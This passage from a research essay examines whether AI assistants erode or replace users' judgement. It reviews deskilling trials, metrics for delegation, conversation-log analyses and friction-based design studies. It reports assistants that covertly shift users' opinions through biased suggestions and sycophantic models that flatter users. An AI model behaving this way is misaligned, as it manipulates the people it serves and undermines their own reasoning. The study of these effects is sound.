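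This is the distinction between offloading and surrender, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that access to AI has effects. The researchers randomised access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it. People who ask for hints may be more interested in the task and might have done better anyway. Fan points out that some trials, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, have randomised the type of help on offer, but none has randomised how much of the thinking people do. It is therefore likely, but not established, that handing over the reasoning causes the loss.

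### Evidence from schools and hospitals

Fifteen-minute trials can't show the effects of years of use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, but without random assignment. It uses data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to manipulate on the screen. The graph problems act as a kind of control group. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, and didn't detectably change among ten-year-olds.

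*Faster Completion, Less Learning* then analyses 6,698 answers that students gave in supervised placement tests. The odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students could previously solve a typical word problem, that would leave about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. An organisation that lets people take the second unaided test at home may therefore record an improvement even if their unaided skills have declined.

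It is hard to think of anything except AI that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better at them when unsupervised. But nobody observed the students using AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The margin of error is also wide, and the odds could have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, though the result does not favour the platform.

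A study of doctors is a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, and 1,443 examinations they carried out without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study has a baseline and an unaided retest but no control group, so the rate could have fallen without any loss of skill if the later patients were healthier or the doctors were busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

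Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. The patients in the last phase were different, and the increase from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

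The Norwegian study gives good reason to doubt that a period of AI use always weakens doctors' skills, but it can't rule out a moderate loss. It had no separate control group either, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. Even for the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to what Budzyń and colleagues found.

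Surveys are even weaker evidence. Michael Gerlich found that people who use AI tools more often do worse on measures of critical thinking, and Dolan quotes him calling the correlation strong. But Gerlich didn't give anyone an AI tool or take one away. People who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often, or something else, such as education, may affect both.

Good studies are scarce even in education, where researchers have done much of this work. Fan cites reviews which find that AI improves short-term performance but leave it uncertain whether the benefit carries over to new problems. Few of the studies in these reviews provide strong evidence of cause and effect. In another review that Fan cites, only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting an effect.

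### Learned skills and basic abilities

In their review, Cash, Kelly, Macnamara and Risko distinguish practised skills from basic abilities, and this distinction helps in deciding what a removal test should measure. Dolan explains that practice protects a skill against forgetting, while training on a particular task changes basic abilities very little in either direction. Someone who stops doing long division gets worse at it, but the memory and attention they used probably stay much the same.

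A general intelligence test would therefore be a poor removal test. A social worker could do as well on it as ever and still have forgotten how to assess a family. A low score on a test of that skill wouldn't mean AI had made her less intelligent. She might recover the skill with a few weeks of practice, though few of the studies have checked whether people do.

Cash and colleagues don't know how long-term use affects people's ability to monitor their own thinking, or whether young children are more vulnerable than adults. They also say people might misremember an AI's ideas as their own. If Ana did this with the reasons in the message to her brother, she might pass an unaided test a month later because she had memorised the assistant's reasons.

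### Why a loss on removal doesn't prove replacement

Otto, too, would fail a removal test. He can't find the museum without his notebook, yet Clark and Chalmers considered the notebook part of his thinking. We would therefore expect performance to drop when a tool is removed, whether the tool extended the user's thinking or the user had delegated judgement to it.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues partly address this problem by separating the loss of a useful tool from a change in the person. The social workers in the example scored 85% with the assistant and 52% without it, a drop of 33 points. But the controls scored 61%, so 24 of those points come from losing the assistant's help, which would lower anyone's score. Only the other 9 points reflect a change in the users themselves. If they had also scored 61%, they would have depended on the assistant for good results without losing any ability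 by using it.

Even the 9-point loss doesn't prove that the assistant replaced anyone's judgement. A defender of the extended mind could accept the loss and say that the ability now belongs to the social worker and the assistant together. How convincing this is depends on which ability has declined. A bookkeeper who has become slow at long division after years with a calculator can still judge which figures belong in the accounts. But if the social workers can no longer tell which facts about a family matter, they have lost part of their judgement. A single score can't distinguish these cases, so a good removal test would separately measure how well people pick out the relevant facts, weigh them and notice what is missing.

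It also helps to remove only the part of the assistance in question. Taking away Ana's notes along with the assistant would mostly test whether she remembers the date of each fall. Letting her keep her notes and a calculator, and removing only the list of considerations and the recommendation, would come much closer to testing whether she can still judge for herself.

A user can also pass a removal test after letting the assistant replace their judgement. Suppose Ana adopts the recommendation about her father late one night without weighing anything. The next morning she can judge as well as before, so a removal test would find no loss, even though the assistant replaced her judgement in that decision. The test detects only how repeated use affects an ability, and it can't show whether she handed over a particular decision.

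Ana can't run a proper removal test on herself because she has no baseline or control group, and her question may have no correct answer. But she could close the assistant and explain the decision to her brother on the phone. If she can't get beyond "it seemed the safest thing", she has learned something about how well she understands the decision, though not whether the assistant is to blame. Dolan describes experiments that suggest it might be partly to blame. People who had learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary wrote shorter, less factual and less original advice than people who had used a web search, even when both groups had seen the same facts.

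### What else assistance leaves behind

A person can keep all their skills and still pick up a bad habit from using an assistant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the term "residual human state" for everything relevant that a person carries forward from using AI, including their skills, biases, motivation and tendency to rely on it.

In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues on 86 medical students, some practised diagnosis with an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult kind. These students learned the AI's mistake and, when they later worked without the AI, got 26% of the difficult cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had practised alone. On the other cases they made almost no errors, while those who had practised alone got about 2% wrong. Someone who tested the students without the AI on only those other cases would have concluded that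 it had done slightly more good than harm.

A poorly chosen set of questions can also make people look more skilled than they are. Cabitza and Vicente studied 289 medical students, some of whom received only advice from an AI, while others also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. On later unaided cases that depended on a hidden clue, the students given feedback were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those given only advice. But the right answer to all these cases was "positive", so the feedback may have taught students to spot the clue or just made them readier to say "positive". The second explanation is a real possibility because the students given feedback were less accurate than the advice-only group on the ordinary cases.

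The assistant might have a lasting effect on Ana's priorities. If months of advice about falls have taught her to put safety first, she may reason competently about her aunt's care without help and still rank safety above everything else because the assistant did. A test of her reasoning would miss this change. Asking her to rank the considerations before and after those months, and comparing her rankings with those of people who had no assistant, might reveal it.

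### Formulas for amplification and delegation

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes four measures to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that takes over their reasoning. They use the person's score alone, the AI's score alone and the score of the two together:

- **Cognitive Amplification Index** = (joint score − better of the two separate scores) ÷ better of the two separate scores
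- **Dependency Ratio** = AI's score ÷ joint score
- **Human Reliance Index** = 1 − Dependency Ratio
- **Human Cognitive Drift Rate** = change in the person's unaided score ÷ time between the two tests

In the paper's example, an engineer working alone diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 92%. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80, or 0.15, so the pair correctly diagnoses 15% more faults than the AI alone. The dependency ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.87, which the paper describes as a risk of delegation.

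The amplification index is useful, because a team that does worse than the AI alone has gained nothing in accuracy from the person's involvement. The dependency ratio is much less useful, since it doesn't measure dependence. Suppose someone who scores 60% alone never opens an assistant that would score 80%. The "joint" score is 60%, so the ratio is 1.33, higher than the engineer's. Similarly, in the paper's own simulation, simulated people who relied on AI as little as possible had a ratio of 1.48, while those who delegated everything had a ratio of 1.00. The paper interprets values above 1 as a sign that the person and the AI are working together badly, but a measure of that shouldn't be called a dependency ratio. Whenever the AI is better than the person, the ratio also adds no information to the amplification index, because it equals 1 ÷ (1 + the amplification index).

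The drift rate is the closest measure to a removal test, but it doesn't include a comparison with a control group. For the social workers, it would be −8 points over three months, although the loss attributable to assistance was 9 points. For the puzzle solvers, it would be positive in every group, and the paper counts any rate of zero or more as a sign of amplification. People with easy access to help would therefore pass, although they appear to have learned less than people without it. Subtracting the control group's drift rate would fix this.

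A drift rate near zero can also mean there is little skill left to lose. In the simulation, people who delegated everything ended with very little skill, but their average drift rate at the end was −0.0004, close to the 0.0001 of those who used AI as little as possible. Anyone using this measure needs to report the skill level as well as its rate of change.

The paper tested the formulas only on simulated people, so it can't show how quickly real people lose skills. The simulation assumed that people learn about 48 times faster alone than with AI, and that relying on AI makes their skills decay. It also assumed at first that assisted work is only as good as the AI's own, and none of 2,640 combinations of settings produced amplification. Adding a term that let the person's skill improve the joint result produced amplification in 46% of the runs. Both results follow largely from the assumptions,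 but they illustrate the sensible point that keeping people skilled won't improve joint work unless they have some way to use their skills in it.

### When a lost skill matters

Most people have lost skills to technology and don't miss them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose "governable dependence" rather than independence from AI. Under it, people can see what they depend on and keep the abilities their role still requires. Those abilities vary by role, but losing one is clearly a problem in three situations.

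The first is when the user has to check the assistant. A social worker who signs an assessment is supposed to notice if the assessment is wrong, and this takes much the same skill as assessing the family herself. A loss of 9 points is serious for her even if the assistant has improved her everyday work. She may also find the loss hard to notice, because judging her own work takes some of the same skill. Ana needs far less skill to check the total cost of the care home. She can get worse at adding figures as long as she can still tell that £9,000 a week must be a mistake.

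A loss of skill also matters if the user might have to work without the assistant. An endoscopist whose AI system fails during an examination can't wait an hour for it to return, as a programmer often can. How much the loss matters also depends on how often the user has to work unaided, how much harm a mistake would do, and how quickly the skill comes back with practice.

Finally, a loss matters when the user wanted to learn, and slower improvement then counts as a loss even if nobody gets worse. A student who copies answers about fractions may have no use for fractions themselves, but Liu and colleagues point out that algebra depends on them. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have made an especially bad trade, since they learned less and didn't save a significant amount of time. A developer who needed the library only once might reasonably have accepted the lower test score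 if the AI had saved her an afternoon.

It won't matter much if Ana forgets most of what she learned about fees and contracts. But if her father goes for a trial stay, she will have to judge whether he is settling in or has only stopped complaining. The assistant won't see him during the stay, so its advice will depend on what she has noticed.

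## Look for the shift in everyday use

Few people who use an assistant at home could run a proper removal test on themselves. Asking them whether the assistant has started judging for them would be much easier, but it works only if they can tell.

### Whether users notice

The best evidence comes from experiments in which an assistant quietly favours one side while people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed it to either praise or criticise social media.

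People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that criticised it had a similar effect in the other direction. When asked afterwards for their own opinion, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

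Most people didn't notice the bias. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their view, compared with 30% when it disagreed. About 34% of people said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument when it shared their view, and about 20% said so when it didn't.

Some of the people who denied any influence were probably right. The favourable assistant raised approval of social media by 10 percentage points, so many people may have answered as they would have without it. But they misjudged the assistant itself. Independent raters found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side, yet more than half of the people who disagreed with it called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

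Laziness doesn't fully explain the effect. People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and the bias also appeared in posts by people who spent four to six minutes writing. It was there from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument would probably have built up gradually. Jakesch and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have interrupted people's own thinking and made them spend time considering the assistant's view.

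In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study on more serious questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, and biased suggestions moved their opinions almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect people from the suggestions' influence.

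Science News reports that opinions also shifted toward the assistant's view among people who accepted none of its suggestions. This influence is hard to detect by examining the finished text, because a person may have typed every word herself.

These experiments are most like Ana typing the message to her brother while the assistant keeps finishing her phrases. A recommendation is easier to notice, because she asked for it and can see where it begins and ends. Her list of considerations is harder to notice than a recommendation but easier than the finished phrases. Three of its four items favoured the care home, and she was already frightened about falls, so the list largely agreed with her. In the 2023 experiment, people were worst at noticing a bias they shared.

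Assistants may also agree with their users too readily. The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". If Ana says her assistant gave her a balanced view, she may mean only that it raised the concerns she already had.

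### Remembering whose idea it was

People may notice an assistant's help at the time and forget it later. In 2025, Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked them which ideas and texts had involved AI. People were less accurate about work they had done with the chatbot, and least accurate when they had used it for only the idea or only the text.

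Ana's message to her brother is mixed in this way, combining her facts with the assistant's reasons. If someone asked her a month later which reasons she had thought of before reading the draft, she might sincerely say that her father's loneliness was one of them. Comparing her answer with the log would make it more useful. If loneliness first appears there in the assistant's list, she has probably misremembered, though she may have worried about it for weeks without typing it.

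People may be better at sensing how much effort they have put in. In Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's experiments comparing chatbot summaries with web searches, people who read summaries felt less invested in the advice they wrote. Feeling that a view isn't quite one's own can therefore be a good reason to look at it again. That feeling is weak evidence by itself, since Ana might disown the decision just because she hates having to make it.

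### Questionnaires

Researchers have tried to measure people's control over AI by asking about their general habits. Lu, Chen and Wei introduced a questionnaire in *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* (2026). Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking. People rate how far they agree with nine statements about knowing what AI does well, checking what it produces and adjusting how much they use it. The researchers tested the Chinese version on 960 students in three samples.

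People's answers to the nine statements were very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, ranged from 0.885 to 0.933 out of a maximum of 1. But 313 of the 960 students, almost a third, gave the same answer to every statement. Some may have meant it, while others may have just clicked down the column. Either way, they make the scale look more consistent, because their nine answers match perfectly. When the researchers removed these students from the third sample, alpha fell from 0.885 to 0.810.

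It is also unclear what the scale measures. Scores correlated at 0.70 with scores on a general metacognition questionnaire, so the scale may mostly capture how reflective people believe they are. Its correlation with dependence on AI was only −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Without the students who gave identical answers, the correlation was −0.07, which could be due to chance. A high score is therefore almost no help in judging whether someone depends on AI too much.

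Lu and colleagues found a better result for "autonomous offloading", using AI to support one's thinking while staying in control of it. The correlation was 0.38, though it fell to 0.21 without the identical answers. But they measured this by self-report too, with statements such as "AI helps me think more broadly, but I make the final decisions myself". Ana could agree with that statement the morning after she adopted the recommendation without weighing anything, because she is still the one who books the care home.

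*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of what such questions miss. It studied 43 software engineering students who spent a semester building web applications in teams and were encouraged to use AI. After each of the project's two phases, the students rated statements about how AI had affected their work. Almost all said it had saved time or helped them reach their goals. The main hint of trouble was that 15 students after the first phase and 14 after the second disagreed that AI had helped them learn software architecture, the overall design of a program.

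The students' written answers and group discussions were much more worrying. Some described getting stuck in code they had produced with AI and couldn't understand, then relying on AI even more to get unstuck. A moderator asked one group what they did with information they couldn't check. One student said "I would try to keep going" and another said "Cross your fingers", while four others nodded.

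Students repeatedly denied that they had let AI make architectural decisions. Yet one had used it to find out which files the server side of the program needed and what to put in them, which decides much of the architecture. Cassee and colleagues don't think the students were misrepresenting what they did, and suggest that some may not have recognised how important these decisions were. Ana was in the same position when her agent filled in the booking form, because she never saw the question about whether her father agreed to come.

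The study can't show how common this was, because one researcher coded the discussions and the team chose not to count how many students had surrendered their judgement. The rating questions covered topics such as time saved, learning and AI's influence on the architecture, but not whether students had handed in code they couldn't explain. More pointed closed questions might have revealed more.

The difference between the students' denials and their examples suggests that it is better to ask people about specific events. If they are asked "Did you make the decision yourself?", they may describe the kind of person they are. If they are asked "What did you do the last time it told you something you couldn't check?", someone else can compare their answer with what happened. Ana's brother would learn more by asking her how she arrived at only two options than by asking whether the choice was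 hers.

Some students noticed the problem and changed course, but only after a failure or after learning something new. One team accepted whatever the AI produced until its project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and only afterwards concluded that the AI couldn't handle it without more structure from them. Ana is unlikely to see such a clear failure. If a care home is slightly wrong for her father, she may think he is just taking time to settle in.

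### What conversation records show

Researchers can study everyday use through conversation records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The largest published analysis is *Who's in Charge?*, which covers about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. All are from the consumer version of Claude, and two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't match those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly rated the potential for three kinds of harm:

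- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information.
- **Value-judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for example by having it write every message to a partner.

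They also rated four conditions that might make these harms more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, becoming attached to it, depending on it to function, and being in a vulnerable state.

A small AI model first discarded conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure, following written definitions with examples. It also summarised the behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar summaries to find common patterns.

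Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate for each of the other two kinds was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300.

These averages are a poor guide to conversations like Ana's, because about 40% of the sample concerned software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. The figure was about 5% for healthcare and wellness and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and Ana's question about her father falls into both of these categories.

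The researchers could see what happened afterwards only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, people had acted against their own values. Many of these people had messaged partners, relatives or people they were dating, using words that the assistant wrote or coached. They often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

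The people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in this sample, but they don't conclude that none occurred. Such cases would be very hard to find this way, because someone whose priorities have shifted may see nothing to complain about.

Users' ratings don't reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that someone had acted against their values or made a judgement that didn't reflect them. A satisfied user may have received excellent help or may have stopped thinking,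 as the confidence gains in Shaw and Nave's puzzles also suggest.

The problem also seems to have grown. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, and it rose even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say why. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have come to trust the assistant more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

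None of these figures measures delegated judgement directly. If Ana lets the assistant choose between two care homes that she has visited and likes, she delegates a judgement without being disempowered. If she carefully weighs a summary that leaves out the blood-pressure tablet, she may be disempowered even though she made the judgement herself. Action distortion comes closest to delegated judgement. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself.

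### Approving what an agent does

Agents leave a different kind of record because many ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so the change may not mean that people were gradually giving up control. Many of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole, stepping in when something went wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent that writes code, because the user can run the code to see if it works.

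It would suit Ana's booking less well, because by the time she notices that the agent has told the care home her father agrees to come, the home may already have rung him. If the agent had asked for her approval first, the most useful detail in the record would be how long she took to give it. Someone who approves a two-page form in three seconds hasn't read it, unless she saw it earlier. A high approval rate is much weaker evidence of careless approval, because most of a good agent's actions should be approved.

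### Why most alarms can be false

A company could use a detector to search its records for users who have stopped judging for themselves. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if real cases were rare.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a real case. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the real cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would give these results:

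| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary conversations, but there are 999 ordinary conversations for every real case.

The same detector's alarms are right much more often where real cases are common. If 8 conversations in 100 were real cases, about 89% of its alarms would be right. Searching conversations about family decisions therefore makes more sense than searching everything.

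A second check also helps, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second detector, just as accurate as the first, checks the 1,089 flagged conversations. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, it will flag 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 others, so 89% of the conversations flagged by both will be real cases. If the second detector is the same model with the same instructions, it will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

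The rater in *Who's in Charge?* flagged only 0.076% of all conversations, roughly 1,140, as severe for reality distortion. It must therefore have correctly left unflagged far more than 99% of the conversations that weren't severe. But this doesn't show how many of the flagged conversations were real cases, because a false-alarm rate of just 0.04% would account for about half of them.

The researchers' check is too small to settle this. One person rated 50 conversations on seven measures, and the model matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The first, smaller model also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated as moderate or severe for at least one kind of harm. So the patterns the researchers describe are more convincing than the rates, which could be too high or too low and which the researchers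 say aren't precise estimates.

### What a conversation record leaves out

Most of Ana's thinking is not in her log. On the night she asked which option was better, she may have had no view, or she may have already decided after spending the afternoon at her father's kitchen table. The log would contain the same question in both cases. *Who's in Charge?* treats "What should I do?" as a common sign that people are handing over decisions. It often is, but people also ask it to test a decision they have already made.

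The log also leaves out any checks she made elsewhere. She might have read the recommendation, rung her father's doctor about the tablet, argued with her brother for an hour and then typed "perfect, I'll send this". Someone who reads only the transcript would think she accepted the draft without question.

The log also usually can't show whether she chose to defer or drifted into it, because she may type the same words in both cases. A record would help only if she had written down her intention first, for example "I'm happy with both homes, so just pick the cheaper one".

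All these gaps could make Ana look more dependent than she is, but others hide dependence. If she regrets the decision, she may tell her brother and never mention it to the assistant. If she copies the assistant's reasons into a notebook and returns a week later to discuss them as her own, she will look like someone with firm views. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't have followed her from the notes to the sums, the list and finally the verdict, a shift that appears only across months of records.

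### Privacy

The details that would show whether Ana still judges for herself are also the most private. A researcher would want her whole log since the spring, her phone calls and an interview. The log alone records her father's medicines, his falls and what she really thinks about looking after him, and he never agreed to let anyone study it.

*Who's in Charge?* limits this intrusion by having AI models process the conversations and give the researchers only summaries of groups of conversations. This is a reasonable compromise for measuring how common a pattern is, and the researchers published their instructions to the models so that other companies could repeat the analysis. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, so they have to trust a company's account of its own product, which is easier here because the findings are unflattering.

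Using the same methods to identify individuals would be much harder to justify. If a company contacted everyone flagged by the detector in the example, it would wrongly approach 999 people to reach 90 real cases. It would tell people in family crises that it had examined their conversations and doubted their judgement. An employer who searched social workers' logs would also read about the families those workers help.

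Ana can avoid most of these problems by reading her own log. She already knows what it contains, and she can fill in the afternoon at the kitchen table and the call to the doctor. She may be too generous to herself, so it would help to ask her brother what he remembers before she tells him what she found.

### A finding about Ana

No single sign would show that the assistant replaced Ana's judgement, since each has an innocent explanation. These four are worth looking for together:

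| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She asked for a verdict without giving a view of her own | The log | She had a view and didn't type it |
| She acted on the answer without questioning it | The log and the date of the booking | She questioned it with someone else |
| She remembers the assistant's reasons as her own | Her account, compared with the log | She had thought of them earlier |
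| She can't say what would have changed her mind | A conversation with her brother | She is tired, or upset by the question |

The signs are stronger evidence when they come from different exchanges. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that Ana delegated the judgement (odds of 1 to 4), and that each sign is three times as common among people who delegated as among people who didn't. One sign raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three unrelated signs raise them to 27 to 4, or 87%. But if all three come from one late-night exchange, they may add little to each other, because a tired person types less, asks fewer questions and edits less, whatever she was thinking about beforehand.

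Concluding that Ana delegated her judgement would therefore require at least one sign from the log, one from her own account and one from somebody who talked to her that week, as well as a proper search for evidence that she did weigh the reasons. If she rewrote a message, called the doctor or is remembered by her father as asking what he would miss most, that should count as strong evidence that she did, because people rarely do such things if they have stopped thinking about the question.

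Suppose the log shows that at midnight Ana asked which option was better, gave no view of her own, and two minutes later asked for the message to her brother. Her father says she never asked him about the move. When her brother asks what would have changed her mind, she can't think of anything. She remembers the point about loneliness as her own, although it first appears in the assistant's list. It would then be fair to conclude that the assistant settled the question. Only Ana can say whether she meant to let it, and she should try to answer before she rereads the recommendation.

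The finding would apply to that decision and not to her judgement in general. If the care home hasn't yet taken a deposit, she can still ask her father.

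## Choose features that keep the user judging

When Ana asked at midnight which option was better, the assistant could have asked for her view before giving its own. This would have added friction, meaning a deliberate demand for effort. Designers can also delay the assistant's help, replace answers with hints, show users how much they hand over to the assistant, mark what it is unsure about, or reward users for being right. Slowing people down isn't useful in itself. A feature is worth having if it helps users tell right advice from wrong or, where no answer is right, gets them to weigh reasons they would otherwise have skipped.

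### Asking for the user's answer first

A user who answers before seeing the advice can compare the two, and has a reason to read the explanation if they differ. The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates ChatGPT. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

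When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three hurdles. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions, at 56% and 57%, so the hurdles must also have made people reject some good advice. The paper's figures imply that people followed about 72% of the right suggestions without a hurdle and 67% with one. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from roughly 8 percentage points to 19. The three hurdles didn't differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having users answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

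People found the versions with hurdles more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got the whole task right more often with the hurdles, but the improvement among the others could have been due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study in which three such hurdles did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent.

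Answering first isn't enough with language models either. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had about 400 people answer hard logic questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some people saw the plain advice, and others saw it with one of three changes. These are the follow rates when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

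| Change to the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| A disclaimer telling the user to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| The argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Even after committing to an answer, people followed more than half of the wrong advice when it was presented unchanged. Only the disclaimer clearly made them more selective about which advice they followed. Highlighting and leaving out the answer mostly made them follow less advice, whether right or wrong. None of the changes clearly helped on a second task, estimating how many objects were in a picture.

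### Delaying the assistant's help

A designer can also keep the assistant closed until the user has thought for a while. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, using a task much closer to Ana's than a logic puzzle is. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to drop lawsuits against a company that had contaminated the local water, in return for its help in fixing the problem. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and when they could use a chatbot varied.

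An essay earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors. The average scores were:

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, they did worse, although the differences between the 30-minute groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the extra time helped people who began alone much more than people who began with the chatbot. Given 20 more minutes, people who began with the chatbot added almost no arguments beyond those it had already given them.

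Late access made the essays less one-sided than those written without a chatbot, but it didn't raise their scores. With 30 minutes, the average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without a chatbot, while the total number of arguments was about the same. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour that the chatbot had also made. So it seems worth thinking first and then using the assistant to look for arguments on the other side. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) quotes Steven Shaw describing a similar habit: "I always try to think first and then prompt."

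Getting access to the AI late hurts people in a hurry, since those with 10 minutes and late access did worst of all. The scores also count arguments, so they don't measure who made the better decision.

### Hints and questions in place of answers

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have study modes that emphasise guiding questions and leave the student to supply the missing steps. The tutor that gave hints in the Turkish trial shows that this approach can protect learning. But *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. Students also get around the restriction when they can.

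*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a milder version, in which an assistant explained how to approach a fraction problem and gave the full answer only on request. Fewer than 40% of the people who had this assistant and no other feature ever asked for a full answer. The whole group later scored 62% on an unaided test, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real loss.

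Leaving out the conclusion can also discourage people from using good advice. In Bo and colleagues' estimation task, people had to finish a calculation to find out what the assistant recommended. This took them much longer, and they became more likely to ignore the advice even when it would have helped.

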